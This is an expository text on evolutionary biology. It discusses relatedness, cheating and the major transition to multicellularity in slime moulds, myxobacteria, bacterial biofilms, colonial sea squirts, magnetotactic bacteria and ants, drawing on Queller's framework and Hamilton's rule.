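Cheating does not explain every effect of relatedness. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild *Dictyostelium* clones and kept them at high or low relatedness for ten social generations. One clone prevailed in all the high-relatedness populations, while three predominated at low relatedness. Differences in cheating did not account for this result.

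### Myxobacteria

The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* evolved a similar life cycle independently. Its cells hunt other bacteria in large groups, releasing compounds that kill and digest their prey. When they starve, about 100,000 of them build a fruiting body. More than 90 per cent of the cells die in the process, and some of the survivors become spores. Jahan and colleagues suggest that these deaths may be a reproductive division of labour like the one between an animal's body and its germ line.

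Cheats arise easily in *Myxococcus* too. In laboratory populations, mutants that cannot form fruiting bodies properly on their own have become more common by exploiting normal cells, and some populations have gone extinct as a result.

Wild fruiting bodies are again much more genetically uniform than aggregation would suggest. Jahan and colleagues describe a study that sequenced 120 clones from six fruiting bodies. Each contained several genetic variants, but these differed by only a few mutations and shared a recent ancestor, so the variation had come from new mutations within a clone rather than from unrelated cells joining it. The same group had earlier found that fruiting bodies only micrometres apart could belong to different clones.

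Some diversity is inevitable in groups of this size. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) gives the *Myxococcus* genome as more than 9 million base pairs and borrows a mutation rate from *Escherichia coli*, 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per base pair per generation, which implies about 0.005 new mutations per cell division. Among 100,000 cells, the last division alone would leave about 500 with a new mutation. This hardly changes average relatedness, because each mutation is in only a few cells. But *Myxococcus* has no obligatory single-cell bottleneck to separate a mutant from its unmutated neighbours, so they can enter the next fruiting body together.

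On a laboratory plate, swarms from the same clone merge when they meet, but unrelated swarms leave a visible gap between them. Jahan and colleagues caution against assuming that this gap is a defence against strangers. In one experiment, populations from a common ancestor quickly became incompatible even though they had evolved in isolation from each other. The gap might therefore be a by-product of other changes that happens to keep clones apart.

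### Whether aggregates can complete the transition

Jahan and colleagues conclude that aggregative organisms are "not that different from clonal organisms". They also count at least seven independent origins of aggregation among eukaryotes, including one in the wider group that includes animals. None of these origins has led to an organism as complex as an animal or a plant.

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group formation, relatedness, and the evolution of multicellularity*, tested whether this difference is part of a general pattern. They compared 168 species. Groups form by cells staying together after division in 149 of them, and by aggregation in the other 19. They called a species obligately multicellular if it must form a group to complete its life cycle, and facultatively multicellular if it can complete the cycle as single cells.

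| | Clonal groups | Potentially non-clonal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages with obligate multicellularity | 9 of 12 | 0 of 5 |
| Number of cell types | About six times as many | Fewer |
| Sterile cells | About twice as likely | Less likely |

The differences in cell types and sterile cells were statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for shared ancestry. Clonal groups also had about 100 times as many cells as non-clonal groups, and a larger share of sterile cells in species that had any, but these two differences could have been due to chance.

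The result on obligate multicellularity comes from only 17 lineages, but it is hard to attribute to chance. Nine of the lineages are obligately multicellular and eight are not. If the way groups form made no difference, the chance that all five non-clonal lineages would be among those eight is 56 in 6,188, or about 1 per cent. Fisher (2015), whose thesis *The Major Transitions in Evolution* includes the study, adds that the data cover 17 of about 25 known origins of multicellularity. One obligate aggregator among the rest would disprove the claim that only clonal groups complete the transition.

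West and colleagues make this result central to their account of the major transitions. They hold that a completed transition requires mutual dependence and negligible conflict, and judge that slime moulds have neither. They also argue that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for lower relatedness. A larger benefit can help altruism spread, but it does not make the interests of the cell and the group the same.

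Under Hamilton's rule, selection in a clone favours a cell's sacrifice whenever the group gains from it, which is when b/c is greater than 1. In an aggregate, b/c must be greater than 1/r. If it lies between 1 and 1/r, the group would gain from a sacrifice that selection on the cell opposes. At a relatedness of 0.5, this range runs from 1 to 2. However valuable the stalk is, a further sacrifice, such as making it slightly taller, may fall within this range.

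At the relatedness of 0.975 that Gilbert and colleagues measured, the range is only 1 to 1.03. West and colleagues themselves advise biologists to be pragmatic and ask whether conflict is small enough to ignore. It may well be in a typical wild fruiting body, though not in the minority that are chimeras. West and colleagues' argument from mutual dependence is stronger, because amoebae can divide for many generations without forming a group as long as they have bacteria to eat.

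### Relatedness, bottlenecks and time together

Fisher, Cornwallis and West inferred relatedness in most of their species from how groups form, rather than measuring it. *D. discoideum* therefore counts as potentially non-clonal, even though most of its wild fruiting bodies are clones. In effect, they compared groups whose cells stay together after division with groups whose cells come together. These groups differ in relatedness, but also in whether they start from one cell and in how long their cells live together.

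Almost every clonal group in the study begins as a single cell. This raises relatedness, but it also gives all the cells a common developmental history, which could make it easier to coordinate different cell types. Fisher, Cornwallis and West regard this as part of the mechanism rather than an alternative to relatedness, because something must still explain why selection favours having more cell types. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that aggregates would evolve as many types if their relatedness were 1. Some cyanobacteria could help to separate the two effects, because they reproduce by releasing multicellular fragments and so form clonal groups without a single-cell stage. But there are too few such lineages for a statistical test.

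The time cells spend together matters because *Dictyostelium* amoebae feed alone. They form a group only after the food has run out, and only to make and disperse spores. The group can evolve stalk cells, but not cells that specialise in catching or digesting prey for the rest. It would therefore have fewer cell types than an animal even if every fruiting body were a perfect clone. Feeding together does not seem to be enough for obligate multicellularity, since *Myxococcus* cells hunt in groups and have not evolved it. But a loose swarm offers much less scope for specialisation than a body whose cells remain attached.

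High relatedness is not enough to make group living obligate, since three of the 12 clonal lineages remain facultative. A sterile caste is also a poor sign that a transition is complete. The green alga *Volvox carteri* and the slime mould *D. purpureum* both have sterile cells and the same number of cell types, but only *Volvox* must live as a group.

A wild *Dictyostelium* fruiting body is therefore usually a fraternal group, even though it forms by aggregation, but it is not the product of a completed major transition. The fraternal label does not cover every *Dictyostelium* fruiting body, since ten unrelated clones that starve together on a laboratory plate can still build a stalk and make spores. Their cells are alike and some die for the rest, but kinship no longer controls conflict between the clones, so they fit Queller's fraternal column no better than unrelated ant queens that share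 a nest.

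## Bacterial biofilms

A biofilm is a community of microbes living in a matrix that they secrete. Conflict within it depends on how many clones are present and in what proportions, as in a slime mould fruiting body, but also on where each clone is. A cell's nearest neighbours may belong to its own clone, while cells a millimetre away belong to an unrelated one and the whole film contains hundreds of species. The same film can therefore look fraternal or egalitarian, depending on how much of it a biologist samples.

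### How a biofilm forms

A biofilm begins when free-swimming bacteria settle on a surface, such as a tooth or the inside of a pipe. According to *Predator–prey dynamics of Vibrio cholerae on chitin* (2026), the cells then swim less or stop swimming, and secrete a matrix of proteins, DNA and long chains of sugars. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015) write in *Rethinking evolutionary individuality* that this matrix holds the cells together, traps and helps digest nutrients, and protects the cells from predators and antibiotics. The attached cells divide, and if their daughters stay beside them, each founder produces a clonal cluster.

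Passing cells also join, often in a particular order. On teeth, *Streptococcus oralis* is among the first to attach. *Fusobacterium nucleatum* arrives later and links early colonisers to late ones that cannot bind to them directly. Once the film matures, some cells become able to swim again and leave. They or their descendants settle elsewhere, often alongside cells from other films.

Biofilms thus grow both by cells staying together and by cells coming together. Even one species can form groups in either way, as *Bacillus subtilis in defense mode* (2025) shows for this soil bacterium under attack by single-celled predators. Some mutations left daughter cells incompletely divided and joined in filaments, while others made cells produce matrix and clump. Both kinds of group gave protection at only a few tens of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across.

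In *Levels of selection in biofilms*, Clarke (2016) cites three common layouts for multispecies biofilms. Clonal clusters may sit side by side, two species may mix throughout the film, or different species may occupy different layers. In the first layout, the film is clonal at the scale of neighbouring cells, aggregative at the scale of a patch where clusters from different founders have merged, and multispecies as a whole. In the second, even a cell's nearest neighbours often belong to another species.

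### Relatedness at different distances

Suppose a biofilm contains equal numbers of two unrelated clones of one species, and each clone occupies its own sector. Two cells picked at random from the whole biofilm belong to the same clone half the time, so average relatedness is 1/2. Adjacent cells almost always belong to the same clone, so their relatedness is close to 1. Hamilton's rule uses the relatedness between a cell and the cells it affects, so the relevant value depends on how far the cell's products travel.

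Suppose the film is a row of 1,000 cells, with clone A in the first 500 places and clone B in the rest. Each cell secretes an enzyme that equally helps every other cell up to five places away. Only the ten cells nearest the border then help any members of the other clone. Of the 9,970 pairs of helper and recipient, 30 cross the border, so relatedness is 1 − 30/9,970, or 0.997.

| Reach of the enzyme in each direction | Relatedness to recipients | b/c must exceed |
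|---|---|---|
| 5 cells | 0.997 | 1.003 |
| 100 cells | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| The whole row | 0.50 | 2.00 |

If the two clones were mixed at random, relatedness would be about 1/2 at every distance. Sectors therefore favour cooperation only if the product stays fairly close to the cell that makes it.

One cell can also make several products that spread different distances. Kinship might control conflict over a sticky polymer that stays near its producer, but not over a signal that spreads through the whole film. The row on control of conflicts in Queller's table would then need more than one entry for the film.

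### What the experiments measure

In water, a glucose molecule typically moves about 60 micrometres in a second, dozens of times the length of a bacterium. But *Spatial structure* (2026), a review of microbial communities, reports that nearby cells often absorb such molecules before they get far. This can limit nutrient exchange to a few cell lengths.

The cholera bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*, secretes enzymes that break down chitin, the material of crustacean shells, into sugars that any nearby cell can absorb. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes experiments by Drescher and colleagues in which bacteria that made the enzyme competed on chitin flakes with mutants that did not. The non-producers won, even when the researchers used fewer founding cells to put more distance between the two types, because the sugars diffused to both. Occasionally, though, new mutants appeared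 that made extra matrix and formed thick, dense films. In these films, neighbouring cells took up the sugars before they could diffuse far, so most of the benefit went to other producers and the non-producers lost their advantage.

The number of founding cells affects how clones are arranged in a colony. *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* shows *B. subtilis* colonies grown from a mixture of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed green or red. The colours mixed in some colonies and formed separate regions in others. *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers* (2024) varied the density of founding cells a hundredfold and imaged the two-coloured colonies in three dimensions after seven hours. Colony size and colour pattern both changed with founder density.

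*Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* (2022) finds that, across many species, fewer founders consistently lead to more separation between strains. Laboratory colonies can start from a drop containing millions of cells, so they may be much more mixed than biofilms that start from a few cells. Eigentler, Kalamara and colleagues (2022), in *Founder cell configuration drives competitive outcome within colony biofilms*, found that both the location and the density of founders affected competition between strains.

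The number of founding clones in a group also affects whether cheats win. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes siderophores, molecules that capture scarce iron. *War and peace* describes laboratory competitions between siderophore producers and cheats, mutants that used siderophores without making them. Producers won when one clone founded each group, and cheats won when several did.

Living in a biofilm does not always protect cooperation. In *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* (2012), Popat, Crusz and colleagues studied *P. aeruginosa* mutants that did not take part in quorum sensing, the chemical signalling by which bacteria respond to how crowded they are. The mutants exploited products that other cells made in response to the signals. Biofilms containing them were thinner, less dense and easier to kill with antibiotics. The mutants also reduced population growth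 more in biofilms than among free-swimming cells.

The surface can even determine whether matrix producers or non-producers win. *Extracellular-matrix-mediated osmotic pressure drives Vibrio cholerae biofilm expansion and cheater exclusion* (2017) describes colonies started from equal numbers of each. After two days on firm gel (1.5 per cent agar), the non-producers had overgrown the producers and confined them to the centre, where food had run out. On softer gel, the producers expanded and pushed the non-producers to the edge. The strains and their starting ratio were the same on both gels, so they could not have predicted the result on their own.

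Separation between clones helps cells that share a product with their own kind but hinders partners that feed each other. *Impact of spatial distribution* reports that two strains tend to intermix as the colony grows when each supplies something the other needs. A cell in such a film has low relatedness to its neighbours and may benefit from this. It can have a fraternal relationship with its own clone and an egalitarian one with its feeding partner.

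Sharing depends on a cell's ability to take up a product as well as its distance from the producer, so two cells at the same distance can receive very different benefits. *Context-dependent siderophore exploitability shapes microbial community structure* (2026) describes a community of *Escherichia coli* and two other bacterial species, both of which could use the siderophore that *E. coli* made. A second siderophore, pyoverdine, deprived competitors of iron if they lacked the machinery to take it up.

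### Genes that move between cells

Relatedness between two clones, treated so far as a single value, can differ from gene to gene because of horizontal gene transfer, the movement of DNA between cells that are not parent and offspring. Bacteria may take up loose DNA from their surroundings, receive it from a virus, or pass it directly to another cell (conjugation). Many genes that move by conjugation are on plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome. Ereshefsky and Pedroso cite Hausner and Wuertz, who found conjugation rates a thousand times higher in biofilms than among free-swimming bacteria.

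Suppose two unrelated clones mix thoroughly in equal numbers. Only clone A has a plasmid with a gene for a useful secreted enzyme. At first, half of a carrier's neighbours also carry the plasmid. If the plasmid then spreads to 90 per cent of the cells in both clones, 90 per cent of a carrier's neighbours have it. The rest of the genome is unchanged, so average relatedness at the other genes is still 1/2.

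Relatedness at the plasmid's genes also depends on how common the plasmid is elsewhere, because relatedness measures similarity beyond chance. If f is the share of a carrier's neighbours that have the plasmid, and p is its share in the wider population, then

r = (f − p)/(1 − p)

When f is 0.9 and the plasmid is very rare elsewhere, r is about 0.9. If 80 per cent of cells elsewhere carry the plasmid, r falls to 0.5, and if 90 per cent do, r is zero. Transfer therefore raises relatedness only while the plasmid is more common among neighbours than in the population at large.

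Clarke argues that cooperation based on one shared gene is likely to be unstable, because it can work against a cell's other genes. If the enzyme's benefit in the example is 1.5 times its cost, Hamilton's rule favours making it when relatedness times 1.5 is more than 1. Relatedness at the plasmid's genes is 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so selection on those genes favours making the enzyme. Relatedness at the chromosome's genes is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so selection favours a chromosomal mutation that switches the enzyme off. In a true clone, relatedness would be 1 at both sets of genes and this conflict would not arise.

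Bapteste describes an experiment in which Pathak and colleagues (2013) changed only *traA*, a gene for a surface receptor that two species of *Myxococcus* use to recognise partners. A strain of *M. xanthus* given the *M. fulvus* version of the gene could cooperate with *M. fulvus*, and strains with two versions cooperated with a wider range of partners. Transferring a single gene can thus change which cells cooperate, whatever their relatedness at other genes. But the researchers moved the gene themselves, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in nature or whether such cooperation lasts.

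Birch notes that gene transfer, rapid mutation and uncertainty about which cells interact make relatedness hard to measure in microbes. He suggests instead comparing selection within groups with selection between groups. This avoids estimating relatedness but still requires deciding where one group ends and the next begins, which is difficult in a biofilm.

### Are biofilms evolutionary individuals?

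Ereshefsky and Pedroso argue that many multispecies biofilms are evolutionary individuals. A biofilm's matrix separates it from its surroundings, and bacteria at different depths carry out different chemical reactions. Signals coordinate the cells, sometimes across species. Bacteria in multispecies biofilms are often harder to kill with antibiotics than those in single-species biofilms.

Ereshefsky and Pedroso accept that biofilms usually lack a single-cell bottleneck, a substantial reproductive division of labour and a joint line of descent, but they think other processes can have the same effects. An antibiotic may kill most of a biofilm and leave a few survivors to regrow it, which raises relatedness. Gene transfer may spread a new trait through the biofilm without a bottleneck. A biofilm may have dozens or hundreds of parent biofilms, which they think is compatible with individuality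 as long as traits are passed on faithfully. In an earlier paper, Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) used biofilms to defend the philosopher David Hull's account of individuals as interactors, the term that Roughgarden and colleagues apply to holobionts.

The comparison between antibiotics and bottlenecks is weaker than it looks because an animal's bottleneck comes between generations. Antibiotics may reduce one biofilm to a few clones, but cells that leave it can still mix with cells from other biofilms.

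Clarke agrees with Ereshefsky and Pedroso on what an evolutionary individual is, but she doubts that multispecies biofilms pass on their differences. Ereshefsky and Pedroso point to traits that recur across biofilms, such as signalling and matrix production, and to the genes behind them. Clarke replies that selection cannot favour some biofilms over others on the basis of a trait they all have. Inheritance in the relevant sense requires biofilms to differ, and new biofilms to resemble their own parents more than they resemble other biofilms.

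Clarke also presents a dilemma about mutations that help a film. Suppose some cells carrying such a mutation leave to join other cells elsewhere. If the benefit depended on the original combination of species, it will probably disappear among the new cells. If the benefit didn't depend on that combination, as might be true of antibiotic resistance, the trait belongs to the cells that carry it and there is no need to credit it to the film. Sex also breaks up combinations of genes, but Clarke answers that sexual organisms have a limited number of parents and have ways to control which genes pair up.

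Having many parents also leaves very little variation among films for selection to act on, even if inheritance is perfect. If each new film draws its founders equally from 100 parent films chosen at random, and its traits are the average of theirs, the variance among the new films will be only a hundredth of the variance among the parents. The same problem arises in animals that draw their microbes from a common pool.

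Boundaries are also hard to draw. Clarke asks how many biofilms there are in a mouth, and points out that most interactions take place over distances much smaller than a film. These interactions don't divide the film into smaller groups either. In the row of 1,000 cells, each cell affects its own set of neighbours, and these sets overlap along the whole row. Selection therefore has no separate groups to act on, except where a clone or a pair of species forms a distinct cluster.

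A trait that evolved because it benefited whole biofilms would be strong evidence that selection had acted on them. But useful structures can arise without such selection. Some mature films have towers of cells with channels between them, and some biologists have proposed that the channels evolved to carry nutrients in and waste out. Clarke cites a simulation by Nadell and colleagues in which towers and channels formed solely because nutrients were scarce.

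The dispute is mainly about whether differences between biofilms persist in their descendants. Clarke could accept everything Ereshefsky and Pedroso say about bottlenecks and the division of labour and still reject their conclusion, because their evidence of inheritance concerns genes in cells. Attempts to breed microbial communities also support her position. Salazar and Mitri report in *Can a microbial community become an evolutionary individual?* that these attempts have had limited success, and identify the lack of reliable heritable variation as a key reason.

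Some films may still be exceptions. Ereshefsky and Pedroso mention pieces that break off and start new films elsewhere. Like the fragments of a lichen, these pieces could carry a combination of partners into the next generation. Clarke also allows that some bacteria bind to particular species and so might recruit similar partners each time. Her objection is weaker against films that spread mostly in pieces than against typical films that assemble from many sources.

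Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* challenges an assumption behind this exchange, that something must be an individual to be a unit of selection. If Prieto is right, evidence of selection between films would not settle whether they are individuals. It would not show that a major transition had occurred either, since many bacteria in biofilms can still live and reproduce alone. Wilmsen and Kost therefore class biofilms in general as associations of independent units. They make an exception for clusters of bacteria that cannot grow without nutrients from each other, which they treat as physiologically integrated but evolutionarily separate. Even these clusters may break up if the missing nutrients become available in their surroundings.

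### Development in *Bacillus* biofilms

The best evidence that a biofilm develops like an animal or plant comes from a single-species film. Futo, Opašić and colleagues (2021), in *Embryo-Like Features in Developing Bacillus subtilis Biofilms*, measured gene activity and proteins as the film grew. They found distinct stages, with evolutionarily younger genes becoming more active towards the end. Researchers had already linked the age of genes to the timing of their activity in animals, plants and fungi. Tomislav Domazet-Lošo, one of the team, concluded in the Ruđer Bošković Institute's *Evolution No social distancing at the beginning of life* that a biofilm is "a multicellular individual, and not … a pile of individual cells".

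Large changes in gene activity are normal in biofilms. *Metabolic Remodeling during Biofilm Development of Bacillus subtilis* (2019) reports that 2,477 of the 4,348 genes measured, about 57 per cent, changed their activity during development. These changes do not necessarily mean that cells are following a programme for the whole film, because each cell might be responding to local conditions, such as falling supplies of food and oxygen.

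The link with gene age is harder to explain this way, though not impossible. Researchers estimate a gene's age by searching for similar genes in increasingly distant relatives. Jers, Mišetić and colleagues (2025), in *Gene age and genome organization in Escherichia coli and Bacillus subtilis*, used this method to place 71.8 per cent of *B. subtilis* genes in the oldest group, compared with 87.0 per cent in *E. coli*. Younger genes tended to be less active overall, or active only in particular conditions. If an ageing film creates more of those conditions, younger genes would become more active late in its growth even without selection on whole films.

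Researchers also debate whether searches for similar genes give reliable ages. Jers and colleagues, who include some of the 2021 team, acknowledge this debate but defend the method. They also found younger genes to be especially common in stretches of viral DNA within the chromosome, which suggests that some arrived by horizontal transfer. A gene's estimated date of origin may therefore differ from the date its present lineage acquired it.

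Even if a *B. subtilis* film follows a developmental programme, this gives little support to Ereshefsky and Pedroso's case, which concerns films of many species. A *B. subtilis* film that grows from one cell is a clonal group, so any cell that leaves it carries the genes for the whole programme, whereas no single cell does in a film of a hundred species.

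## Colonies and bodies of mixed genotype

Some groups contain several genotypes, unlike a *Bacillus subtilis* film grown from one cell, but still work as units and even have members that are sterile or die when separated from the group. These groups seem to contradict the comparison by Fisher, Cornwallis and West, who found obligate multicellularity only in clonal groups. That comparison could be used to support two claims: that a fraternal transition begins only in a clone or a close family, and that the group breaks down if its relatedness later falls. A group that started as a clone and became mixed afterwards is evidence against the second claim but not the first.

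### Sea squirts that fuse

A colony of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* starts when a single swimming larva settles on a surface and begins to bud. *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model* describes a seven-day cycle in which new buds replace the previous generation of zooids, the small animals that make up the colony. The zooids are genetically identical and share a network of blood vessels, so an undisturbed colony is as fraternal as an animal's body.

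When two colonies touch, they may join their blood vessels and become a chimera. One gene with many alleles determines whether they fuse. According to *High fusibility and chimera prevalence in an invasive colonial ascidian*, colonies usually carry two different alleles of this gene and fuse if they share at least one. Full siblings whose parents had four different alleles between them will share an allele three times in four. If a population had 100 equally common alleles, two unrelated colonies would share one only about 4 per cent of the time. Most fusions in such a population would therefore be between relatives.

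Stem cells that produce eggs and sperm then travel through the shared vessels and settle in the buds of both partners. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* reports that one genotype outcompetes the other and becomes the only source of eggs and sperm in later generations. The same genotypes win repeatedly, their offspring inherit the ability, and the takeover persists even if the colonies separate.

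*Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes an experiment in which colonies with different inherited pigment markers fused for a few days and were then separated and bred. Some produced offspring with their former partner's marker for 15 budding cycles, or about 15 weeks. In a few cases all the offspring had it, so takeover of the germ line can be partial or complete. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that when one partner absorbs the other, the absorbed partner's germ cells quite often survive and take over some or all of the survivor's gonads.

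Fusion can still benefit both partners on average. Suppose two full siblings would each have 100 offspring alone, but only one of them reproduces after fusion. The loser exchanges 100 offspring (relatedness 1/2) for extra nieces and nephews (1/4), so it gains only if the fused colony produces more than 300 young. But if each sibling is equally likely to win, both benefit on average if the total exceeds 200. Because winning is heritable, the odds are often uneven, and a likely loser would do better to stay apart.

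Fusion also weakens the protection that a single-cell bottleneck gives against selfish mutants. The bottleneck leaves a mutant's descendants with only copies of themselves to exploit, but a *Botryllus* genotype that takes over the germ line can exploit other genotypes in the next generation by fusing again. The matching rule limits the damage by making most fusion partners relatives.

### Bacteria that live only in groups

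Multicellular magnetotactic bacteria live in salty, oxygen-poor sediment and contain magnetic crystals that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. Each group, or consortium, is a hollow ball of 15 to 86 cells. It reproduces by doubling its number of cells and splitting into two balls. Cells that come loose die, and nobody has found a single-celled stage. Biologists had assumed that the cells in a consortium were clones, since they stay together after dividing.

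In *Multicellular magnetotactic bacteria are genetically heterogeneous consortia with metabolically differentiated cells* (2024), Schaible, Jay and colleagues tested this by individually sequencing 22 consortia from a Massachusetts salt marsh. The cells within each consortium differed at between 157 and 789 sites in the genome. As a control, the team put 10 to 100 cells from a clonal culture of another bacterium through the same procedure. The consortia had up to 100 times as much variation as the control, so errors in copying and reading the DNA cannot explain the result.

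In *Uncovering the hidden complexity of multicellular magnetotactic bacteria* (2024), Stoy and Ratcliff argue that new mutations cannot explain it either, and suggest that consortia exchange cells. A rough calculation supports them if a consortium divides its cells at random when it reproduces. With 30 cells and the mutation rate of *Escherichia coli*, a consortium would have only about two variable sites, because chance keeps eliminating cell lineages. But if every cell left one daughter in each new consortium, no lineage would disappear, and 157 differences could build up in about 1,300 generations without exchange. Such a consortium would resemble an egalitarian alliance, since each lineage would be guaranteed a place in the next group. Tracking individual cells through a division could show which explanation is right.

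Multicellular magnetotactic bacteria must live as groups but are not clonal. All other known organisms that must live as groups are clonal, and Stoy and Ratcliff point out that this has made it hard to tell whether obligate group living or clonality does more to promote complexity. The bacteria also don't fit the usual contrast between clonal and aggregative groups, because their cells stay together after division but are not genetically identical.

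However, cells that are not clones may still be close relatives. The average genome in the study had 7.7 million base pairs, so even 789 variable sites are only about one in 10,000. Relatedness depends on how variation within a consortium compares with variation across the species. If cells from different consortia typically differed at one site in 1,000, and cells in the same consortium at one in 10,000, relatedness within a consortium would be about 0.9. Schaible and colleagues showed that the cells in a consortium are not strictly clonal, but they did not measure relatedness.

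They also found that some cells in a consortium took up labelled nutrients faster than others. This could indicate specialisation, but Stoy and Ratcliff say there is still no direct evidence of a division of labour. They add that ruling out a hidden single-celled stage would require growing the bacteria in the laboratory, which nobody has yet managed.

### Ant supercolonies

In unicolonial ants, workers and queens move freely among many nests, which together form a supercolony. The largest supercolony of Argentine ants in Europe stretches along 6,000 kilometres of coast. Its workers rear the young of whichever queens share their nest, and a nest may have a great many queens.

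Argentine ants form supercolonies of unrelated individuals in their native range, although biologists once thought they did so only after people carried them abroad. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, compared ants from 158 nests in four native and six introduced populations. In both groups, relatedness between nestmates was indistinguishable from zero once they allowed for differences between supercolonies. The native supercolonies were much smaller, at 25 to 500 metres across.

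That allowance matters because relatedness depends on the population used for comparison. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 90 per cent in one supercolony and 50 per cent in the surrounding area. By the formula used earlier for plasmids, nestmates have a relatedness of zero compared with their own supercolony and (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 compared with the area. Pedersen and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with the ants' competitors. Workers waste their help on unrelated ants if their nest mainly competes with others in the same supercolony, but they help distant kin if the competition is mainly between supercolonies.

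*Unicolonial ants* takes the pessimistic view, describing supercolonies as enormously enlarged families whose workers still behave as if they were among close kin. Selection no longer favours this behaviour, so it should degrade, and selfish variants should spread, such as larvae that develop into queens when the colony needs workers. The ants' evolutionary tree supports this prediction. Unicolonial species are scattered at its tips, as expected if unicoloniality evolves often but such species die out, or abandon it, before they give rise to many others.

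Competition between supercolonies could delay the decline. In *Dynamics and genetic structure of Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range*, Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009) found 11 supercolonies along three kilometres in Argentina. By comparing samples from 1999 and 2005, they estimated that about a third are replaced every year. At that rate, fewer than one in ten would last six years. A supercolony weakened by selfish queens might soon lose its territory to a neighbour. Vogel and colleagues observed the turnover but inferred that competition causes it. Even if they are right, competition would do little to restrain selfishness in the main European supercolony, which has few rivals.

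Some biologists have proposed that supercolonies are becoming a new level of individual, a claim that Kennedy, Uller and Helanterä examine in *Are ant supercolonies crucibles of a new major transition in evolution?* One difficulty is that supercolonies lack clear organisation above the scale of neighbouring nests, as Helanterä (2022) notes in *Supercolonies of ants*. If distant nests never affect each other, cooperation among many nests does not make the supercolony an organism.

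### Two lineages in one male

Male ants normally develop from unfertilised eggs and have one set of chromosomes, but genetic tests of male yellow crazy ants kept finding two, which puzzled biologists. Darras, Berney and colleagues (2023), in *Obligate chimerism in male yellow crazy ants*, showed that the two sets are in different cells. Every male is a chimera of two divergent lineages, R and W.

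A male yellow crazy ant develops when a sperm enters an egg but the two nuclei do not fuse. Each nucleus divides separately, so some of the male's cells have only the mother's genes and others have only the father's. If the nuclei fuse, an R sperm produces a queen and a W sperm produces a worker. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Male yellow crazy ants are real-life chimeras* (2023), nobody yet knows what determines whether the nuclei fuse.

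R cells make up most of the male's body and W cells produce most of his sperm, which looks like a reproductive division of labour between the lineages. Darras and colleagues suggest that the lineages may be competing to enter the germ line. Entering it matters more for W, which reaches the next generation of breeders only through males. R is also passed on through queens, but it needs W sperm to produce the workers that rear those queens.

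These males show that a single-cell bottleneck does not guarantee a clonal body. Each starts as one egg with two nuclei, which give rise to separate cell lineages.

### Queens that produce another species

In the harvester ant *Messor ibericus*, the two lineages are different species. In *One mother for two species via obligate cross-species cloning in ants* (2025), Juvé, Lutrat and colleagues analysed DNA from 390 ants of five *Messor* species. All 164 *M. ibericus* workers were first-generation hybrids whose fathers were *M. structor*, a species that split from *M. ibericus* more than five million years ago. Yet the researchers found *M. ibericus* in 69 Mediterranean populations with no *M. structor* colonies. In Sicily, the hybrids live more than 1,000 kilometres from the nearest known *M. structor* colony.

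The fathers come from the *M. ibericus* colonies themselves. Of 132 males from 26 colonies, 44 per cent were hairy and 56 per cent nearly hairless. DNA from 86 of them showed that the hairy males were *M. ibericus* and the hairless ones *M. structor*. But the *M. structor* males had *M. ibericus* mitochondria, which come from the mother. The researchers isolated 16 queens and tested the eggs they laid within a day. About 9 per cent of the eggs contained only *M. structor* nuclear DNA. One laboratory colony with a single queen produced adult males of both species.

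A queen mates with males of both species and stores their sperm. She uses *M. ibericus* sperm to produce new queens and *M. structor* sperm to produce workers. Some eggs develop with nuclear genes only from the *M. structor* sperm and become clones of the father. These clones can supply sperm to other queens.

Juvé and colleagues think that *M. ibericus* queens first took sperm from wild *M. structor* males and only later began to clone them. Both arrangements still exist, since wild males had fathered 20 of the 164 workers, all in areas where the two species live together, and cloned males had fathered the other 144. Workers can also come to depend on mixed parentage without any cloning. In the related species *Messor barbarus*, Norman, Darras and colleagues (2016, *Cryptic lineages hybridize for worker production in the harvester ant Messor barbarus*) found two lineages in which every worker,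 but no queen, is a hybrid.

Juvé and colleagues call the colony a "two-species superorganism" and compare the cloned males to organelles such as mitochondria. The comparison fits in one respect, because *M. ibericus* eggs now copy a foreign genome that has no colonies of its own. But a young queen inherits her mitochondria from her mother, whereas she must get this genome by mating with an *M. structor* male, perhaps from another colony. Figs and wasps also form new pairs in each generation, which is why they fell short of a major transition. Forming new pairs may matter less in these ants because the cloned males are nearly identical, so exchanging one for another hardly changes the combination.

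### The five cases in Queller's table

The table classifies each case by three of Queller's rows.

| | Units | Reproductive division of labour | Control of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused *Botryllus* colony | Fraternal (like) | Fraternal if one germ line takes over | Fraternal but weak (partial kinship) |
| Magnetotactic consortium | Fraternal (like) | Egalitarian (no sterile cells known) | Uncertain (kinship unmeasured, but cells depend on the group) |
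| Argentine ant supercolony | Fraternal (like) | Fraternal (sterile workers) | Neither, unless supercolonies compete |
| Male yellow crazy ant | Mixed (one species, but lineages with different roles) | Fraternal (mostly R body, mostly W sperm) | Egalitarian (R and W need each other) |
| *M. ibericus* colony | Egalitarian (two species) | Fraternal (sterile hybrid workers) | Both (dependence between species, kinship within the family) |

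The initial advantage also differs between cases. Argentine ants save the effort of defending territory against neighbouring nests, which is an economy of scale and therefore fraternal. *M. ibericus* gets something from *M. structor* that it can no longer produce alone, which is closer to the egalitarian kind of advantage.

The *M. ibericus* colony has a sterile caste, which Queller's table excludes from egalitarian alliances. The alliance between the two species still fits this rule because both reproduce, *M. ibericus* through queens and males and *M. structor* through cloned males. The sterile workers are daughters of the queen and carry genes from both species. Like the eukaryotic cell, the colony contains relationships that belong in different columns of the table.

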